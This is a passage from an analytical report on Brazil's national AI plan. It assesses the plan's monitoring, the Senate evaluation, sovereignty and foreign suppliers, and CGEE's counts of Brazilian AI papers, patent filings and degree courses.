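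The planned supercomputer is meant to rank among the world's top five, a goal that gets harder to reach as other countries build faster machines. Brazil's Santos Dumont computer, after an upgrade in November 2024, ranked 107th. By August 2026 the government was describing the planned machine as one of the ten largest, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026). A target for computing capacity, with a date, would have been easier to plan for and to check.

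### Monitoring the plan

CGEE's second task was to develop a method for monitoring the plan. Penna lists two components: an internal reporting form and a data panel built with business intelligence software, which turns records into charts and tables. Presumably the institutions responsible for the plan's actions fill in the form and the panel combines their answers. The PBIA working group, which includes CGEE, later launched a dashboard for monitoring the actions, according to LNCC's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard*.

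This arrangement can show which actions are late, which makes it a clear advance on EBIA's monitoring report. Its likely weaknesses are that institutions reporting on their own work have a reason to present it favourably, and that a form about actions gives the government little information about their effects. For example, an agency can launch a training course on time even if participants learn little from it.

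The monitoring group reports to the interministerial committee for digital transformation and must give the committee and the CCT a progress report every year. According to the most recent overall figures, which Valadares gave in August 2025, 31% of the actions had been "delivered or started", and the government planned to launch another 48% by the end of the year. The first category is too broad to be very informative, since it includes both finished projects and signed agreements. The remaining 21% have no stated status.

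His figures for individual actions are more useful. The research council CNPq was supporting seven national AI institutes, against a target of four. Finep had lent R$5.7 billion for AI projects, a large part of the credit in the plan. The plan looks most successful in lending, which is also the easiest result to count. Results in public services were weaker. The government had trained 12,000 of a planned 115,000 civil servants and fully structured 6 of 25 planned AI projects, with both targets due by the end of 2026. Many other actions were waiting for approval of the research fund's annual investment plan.

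No annual progress report for 2026 appears to be public. The dashboard may have newer figures, but it is a poor substitute for a dated report. It changes continuously, so readers cannot easily see which targets the government has missed or revised.

### Outside assessments

On 9 July 2025, the Senate's science committee approved Senator Marcos Pontes's request to make EBIA and the PBIA the subject of its annual policy evaluation (Senado Federal, 2025). Pontes wrote the evaluation and delivered it in December. He was partly judging his own work, since he had been science minister when the ministry issued EBIA, but another government was running the PBIA.

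The evaluation, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), is misleadingly titled as a work plan. It applies nine criteria from a Senate guide, including objectives, monitoring, participation, budget and accountability. It draws on official documents and public hearings. Many of the witnesses, including CGEE's director, came from organizations that had helped write the national AI plan or were carrying it out. This approach is reasonable for finding gaps in a policy's design but weak for measuring its results.

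Pontes treats the two documents as one policy, with EBIA as the strategy and the PBIA as the means of carrying it out. He finds EBIA's diagnosis broad and coherent, but says it lacks a consolidated set of baseline indicators. Four years after EBIA, the country had CGEE's list of 56 indicators but no agreed starting values. He concludes that the PBIA's effectiveness depends on turning guidelines into measurable and transparent results. Targets are missing from the published annexes, which supports his criticism.

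Eleutério and Schafer (2025) argue that both documents take a technocratic approach to education, putting automation, data collection and managerial control before teaching. They also find no clear guidelines on training teachers. The annex partly supports these criticisms. Three of the six immediate actions in education concern attendance, food invoices and predicting dropout, but the other three concern learning, and a structuring action would create laboratories to train teachers in AI. The criticism is therefore somewhat overstated as a description of the plan's aims, but fair about its level of detail, since the teacher-training action has only a few lines.

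The most difficult objection concerns sovereignty, which is one of the plan's ten premises. The plan acknowledges that Brazil depends on foreign companies for AI chips. In August 2026 the government announced R$2.3 billion for AI infrastructure. Of this, R$1.3 billion would pay for infrastructure in partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, and R$1 billion would buy the supercomputer, for which the government hoped to partner with the American company Nvidia (Bernardes, 2026, *Governo equilibra Plano Brasileiro de IA*). Using suppliers from two rival countries makes it harder for either country to cut Brazil off completely, but Brazil would still depend on both and could not easily replace an American system with a Chinese one at short notice.

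As far as the plan contains an answer, the government takes sovereignty to mean control and growing national capacity, and sees foreign partnerships as a way to achieve them. MCTI defines the sovereign cloud as infrastructure that only public bodies or public companies manage. A cloud that runs on foreign technology can therefore still count as sovereign. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, reported in November that Serpro's planned cloud may run on such technology. Public management would give the state more say over where its data are stored and who can read them, but it would do much less to protect the state if a supplier stopped providing updates or spare parts.

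To control its AI systems and data, the government also has to know what it has. Queiroz found that by November 2026 the federal government was running more than 300 AI systems in 78 public bodies and developing another 600, but had not yet formalized a general policy for governing them. Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public-sector management, acknowledged that the government did not know about some of its databases. Action 28 of the plan is to catalogue them.

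## 2025 and 2026: mapping AI research, patents and university courses

In March 2025, while government bodies were still reviewing the AI plan, CGEE published *The Brazilian Landscape of Science, Technology, and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The report is much broader than CGEE's 2021 count of publications. It covers papers, research units, patent filings and policy, and assesses Brazil's strengths and weaknesses.

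### A study for the Dutch mission

CGEE's Digital Technologies Observatory (OTD) produced the report. The OTD collects data on digital technologies for policymakers, companies and researchers, and also maps laboratories and follows public policies. It is separate from OBIA, which NIC.br runs.

The report came out in the last week of March, according to Nascimento's (2025) article for the state news agency, *Brazil is yet to fully explore commercial use of AI, specialist says*. In the longer Portuguese version, Nascimento adds that the Dutch diplomatic mission in Brazil commissioned the report. The mission promotes cooperation in science and technology, which the Dutch and Brazilian governments formalized in a 2011 memorandum, according to Netherlands and You's *Netherlands Innovation Attaché Network*.

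Caetano Penna, the CGEE director who co-wrote the report, told Nascimento that the aim was to show the world Brazil's potential in AI. He also called the report independent and said it confirmed the national plan's potential. The client was foreign, which supports the claim of independence, but CGEE had helped write the plan, so its approval is weak evidence of the plan's potential. This is no reason to distrust the report's figures, several of which are unflattering.

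### Publications: 15th or 20th in the world

The main results are in the slides that Penna showed the Senate in October 2025. The OTD counted Brazilian papers in the Web of Science, as CGEE had done in 2021. The slides don't include the search terms, but the new search was probably much wider. The yearly chart's scale runs to 4,000 papers, which suggests a peak above 3,000, whereas the earlier count peaked at just over 1,400.

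The research themes also suggest a wide search. The OTD found five:

- optimization and computational methods, such as algorithms and simulation
- AI and machine learning, including neural networks and decision support
- environment, natural resources and sustainability
- engineering and technology, from robotics to structural engineering
- health and biomedical research

The first two are the largest. "AI and machine learning" is only one of five themes in a study of AI, so the count probably includes many papers on optimization or engineering that other analysts would leave out.

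Over the long period, Brazil ranks 15th in the world in AI publications, with 1.6% of the world total and 46% of Latin America's. The whole region therefore produces only about 3.5% of the world total, so leading it is a modest achievement. Mexico ranks 25th and Colombia 50th. At the Senate hearing, Penna compared Brazil's AI share with its 1.8% share of the world's scientific publications in all fields, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). The AI share is about 0.89 times the overall share, so Brazilian science is slightly less specialized in AI than world science is, provided that both percentages cover similar years.

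In 2023 alone Brazil ranked 20th. Nascimento describes this as a fall from 15th, which is a little misleading because 15th is Brazil's rank for more than two decades of papers combined, while 20th is its rank for a single year. A country can publish more papers than another over the whole period and still publish fewer in the final year.

The end date of the long period is also unclear. Nascimento gives the period as 2000–2022, while Penna, interviewed in the same article, said 2000–2024. The difference hardly affects the explanation, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce the rank.

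Penna attributed the recent slowdown to the pandemic. He contrasted it with 2013–2022, when Brazil ranked 13th, and said the pandemic had not affected that period, although it includes 2020 to 2022. The pandemic disrupted research everywhere, so it would lower Brazil's rank only if it hurt Brazilian research more than research in competing countries. Faster growth elsewhere is at least as likely an explanation, as it was for Brazil's fall in Brandão's Scopus ranking.

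### Where the research units are

The OTD also counted 144 research units working on AI-related topics. São Paulo has 41, Amazonas 22, Rio de Janeiro 14, Minas Gerais 13 and Pernambuco 10. The other 21 states and the Federal District have 44 in total.

Amazonas ranks a surprising second, which Penna attributed to the Manaus Free Trade Zone, an industrial district where manufacturers receive tax breaks. That fits the division by sector, in which industry and manufacturing lead with 30 units. Health has 25, corporate and management applications 20, and mobility and logistics 15. The remaining 54 include units in education, agriculture, telecommunications and energy.

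A small laboratory and a large institute each count as one unit, so Amazonas, which has more units than Rio de Janeiro, doesn't necessarily do more AI research. The map is more useful for finding possible partners, which is presumably what the Dutch mission wanted, than for comparing the capacity of states.

### What counts as an AI patent

The OTD counted AI patent filings at INPI from 2000 to 2024. According to Penna's slides, Philips and Qualcomm hold 6% of all AI patents registered in Brazil, but the accompanying chart shows applications rather than granted patents. The 25 largest applicants include electronics, telecommunications, pharmaceutical and car companies, and none of the 25 is Brazilian-owned.

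The slides do not give the total number of filings, but the chart suggests about 22,000. Its two longest bars, apparently Philips and Qualcomm, show 752 and 559 filings. If these 1,311 filings are 6% of the total, rounded to the nearest per cent, the total is almost certainly between 20,000 and 24,000. The 25 largest applicants have 4,451 filings, or about a fifth, so most filings belong to applicants further down the list, although multinationals occupy all the top places.

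INPI had made its own count five years earlier. In *Inteligência Artificial*, von der Weid and Villa Verde (2020) started with a search strategy from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) that combines patent classification codes with keywords. They ran it in a commercial patent database, because INPI's own database lacks some of the codes, and matched the results with INPI's records. They found 5,100 filings between 2002 and August 2019.

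The longer period cannot easily explain why CGEE's total is four times as large as INPI's. Filings in INPI's study peaked at 655 in 2015, and even 25 years at that level would give only about 16,400. For both counts to be right under the same definition, filings would have had to jump to around 3,000 a year after August 2019. It is much more likely that CGEE used a wider definition.

INPI's definition of AI was already broad. WIPO groups AI filings by technique, function and field of use, and one filing can belong to several groups. Only 1,356 of the 5,100 filings concerned AI techniques, nearly all of them machine learning, while 1,711 involved functions such as computer vision. Von der Weid and Villa Verde warn that the definition of AI changes over time, because people come to regard older AI as ordinary technology.

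*Inteligência artificial*, a later count by the Brazilian data company Nexus, found only 264 filings for 2019–2024. Nexus searched the abstracts in INPI's database for the phrase "inteligência artificial" and removed irrelevant results by hand. This search would miss an application for a neural network that reads X-rays unless the abstract contained that phrase.

| Count | Period | Filings | Share from Brazilian applicants | Largest applicant |
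|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGEE | 2000–2024 | About 22,000 (estimate) | Not in the slides | Philips |
| von der Weid and Villa Verde | 2002–August 2019 | 5,100 | 9% | Microsoft |
| Nexus | 2019–2024 | 264 | 60% | Huawei |

The definition also affects whether Brazilians appear to dominate AI patenting at home or barely take part. In INPI's study, foreigners filed about nine applications in ten, while in the Nexus count Brazilians filed most of the applications. Perhaps large foreign companies describe their inventions in narrow technical terms, while small Brazilian applicants are more likely to use the general phrase. INPI's count is the best of the three for most purposes because its search strategy is public and others can repeat it.

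Patent counts for recent years are unreliable because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months. This delay probably accounts for most of the fall that Nexus reports, from 78 filings in 2022 to 13 in 2023 and 4 in 2024.

Philips, a Dutch company, ranked first in a report commissioned by a Dutch client. INPI's study, which had no Dutch client, also listed Philips among the main applicants, so the commission does not necessarily explain the ranking.

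### Does Brazil turn its research into products?

CGEE sorted its findings into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and challenges. The strengths are a comprehensive policy framework, a strong academic base, and distinctive abilities in health and energy. The weaknesses are the regional concentration of research and the gap between research output and patents. The opportunities are growing international collaboration and the use of AI in strategic sectors. The challenges are the emigration of AI specialists and dependence on foreign hardware and infrastructure.

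Counting the policy framework as a strength is generous, since the government had barely begun to carry out the plan. Penna's slides also end with a single path, from regional leadership to deeper expertise in particular sectors and then to global influence. As in the plan, CGEE presents one desired future without alternatives.

CGEE mainly argues that Brazil produces good AI science but turns little of it into products. Its main evidence is that Brazil ranks 15th in publications but has no companies among the leading patent applicants. The Federal University of Minas Gerais ranks first among Brazilian applicants, with USP and Unicamp also near the top. Penna told the Senate that bringing products to market is the job of companies, not universities, and that Brazil needs better ways to transfer technology between them. In health, he suggested combining research funding with the purchasing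 power of the public health service, so that developers would know they had a buyer.

The foreign filings are weak evidence for this claim. A patent protects an invention only where an office has granted it, so a multinational files in every market it considers worth protecting. Philips's applications show that it wants to sell in Brazil, but not where it did the research. It would have filed them even if Brazilian universities were excellent at commercializing their work.

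A better test compares Brazilian papers with Brazilian filings. Von der Weid and Villa Verde report WIPO's finding that the world ratio of AI papers to patents fell from 8:1 in 2010 to 3:1 in 2016. Dividing the 17,800 papers in CGEE's 2021 count by the 462 Brazilian filings in INPI's study gives almost 39:1. This figure is crude because the papers cover a longer period than the filings, and Brazilians who filed only abroad are missing. But even half as many papers would give a ratio of about 19:1, still far above the world's. Brazilian researchers and companies seem to file few AI patents relative to the science the country publishes.

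The link between patents and products is much less certain. Brazilian law protects software mainly by copyright, and von der Weid and Villa Verde warn that patent counts may therefore understate AI development in the country. A start-up can sell an AI service without applying for a patent, and a university can hold a patent that nobody uses. Companies also gain knowledge by hiring graduates, which isn't captured in counts of papers and patents. The citation figures in CGEE's 2004 review suggest that the link between papers and patents is weaker in computing than in drug-making.

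For the same reason, it is hard to tell how strong Brazil is in AI for health. Medicine is the most common field among Brazilian AI filings in both CGEE's results and INPI's study, where it accounts for 72 of the 462 filings. But inventors in medicine may patent more of what they develop than inventors of business software do.

The prominence of universities also needs careful interpretation, because a university can top a list of applicants while hundreds of small companies and individuals together file more. In INPI's study, Unicamp was the leading Brazilian applicant, with 27 filings, about 6% of the Brazilian total. Samsung's Brazilian subsidiary was second, with 22. CGEE also counts that subsidiary as Brazilian, which Penna admitted was debatable. Of the 264 filings in the Nexus count, educational institutions took part in only 35, some of them foreign. Companies filing alone accounted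 for 164 and individuals for 62.

Evidence from outside CGEE is mixed. Kubota and Rosa (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, find that Brazilian companies adopt AI at rates in line with those of European countries. This does not contradict CGEE's claim, because the companies may be using foreign products. Studies presented at a conference of INPI and WIPO in November 2026 support the claim more directly. They found that Brazil has considerable scientific capacity but struggles to turn it into productivity and growth, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Brasil tem capacidade de inovar, mas dificuldade para transformar conhecimento em riqueza*. The studies concern innovation in general rather than AI, and they attribute much of this difficulty to an unsophisticated industrial structure and a lack of finance. If that is right, better technology-transfer offices at universities would help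 only a little, since few companies could use what they offered.

CGEE's claim is therefore probably true, but its counts show only that patents are scarce. Data on licences, university spin-offs and sales of Brazilian AI products would test the rest of the claim.

### The Senate hearing

On 22 October 2025 Penna presented the findings at a hearing for Senator Pontes's evaluation of AI policy. His slides matched every weakness with a measure in the plan. For example, regional computing centres would reduce the concentration of research, and grants for placing researchers in companies would narrow the gap between science and industry. Competitive scholarships would help keep specialists in Brazil, and the supercomputer and sovereign cloud would reduce dependence on foreign technology.

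This defence of the plan shows that its writers had thought of the right problems, but a plan with 81 actions can include something for almost any weakness. The slides give no estimate of how much each action would achieve, such as how many specialists the scholarships would keep in the country.

Penna explained the close match by saying that CGEE had made the diagnosis in advance to support the writing of the plan. The plan was launched in July 2024 and the study appeared eight months later, so he must have meant earlier, unpublished work. This is the most direct statement that CGEE's research influenced the plan, though it comes from CGEE's own director. It also weakens his remark in April that an independent report had confirmed the plan's potential, because if the same diagnosis shaped the plan, the two would be expected to agree.

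In his closing remarks, Penna explained how proposals were selected for the plan, which the published document does not. He said that CGEE had received more than 40 documents and that the proposals included were those that had funding. Luis Fernandes, the acting science minister, told the same hearing that the president's chief-of-staff office had asked for only confirmed sources of money. Available funding therefore seems to have been an important criterion, which would help explain why the plan includes so many existing projects.

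The second concerned targets. According to Senado Federal's transcript, Penna said that CGEE had worked to give each action a numerical or descriptive target and a deadline. The plan did not include these targets and deadlines, but CGEE held the indicators to track them. He expected a public monitoring panel by the end of the year. At least some of the missing targets therefore existed, but the public could not use them to judge the government. Keeping them inside an organization that the ministry supervises also made it easier to change them unnoticed.

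### Counting AI degree courses

CGEE's next mapping project was MCTI's *Mapping of Higher Education Programs in Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (2025–2026)* (2026), which the government published on 21 May 2026. The ministry had requested the study, which has four named authors: MCTI, the ministry's secretariat for digital transformation, CGEE and the AI institute at LNCC. CGEE's share of the work is uncertain because the abstract does not describe each author's contribution.

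The study covers where AI programmes are, what kinds of institution offer them and how the teaching is organized. It is meant to help the government expand training under the plan's second axis and to reveal regional gaps. The abstract does not give the total number of courses or the rule for deciding which ones count. As with patents, that rule matters, because a data science degree may teach much the same material as one with "artificial intelligence" in its title. Universities can also rename courses to attract students, which would increase the number of AI degrees without changing the teaching.

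The mapping provides a baseline for AI-related degree programmes, which EBIA had never had. The 2025–2026 baseline comes late for a plan that started in 2024, because it may already include courses that resulted from the plan. The government can still use it to see whether new courses open in the regions that lack them, but it would have to track graduates' employment to learn whether those courses produce the specialists Brazil needs.
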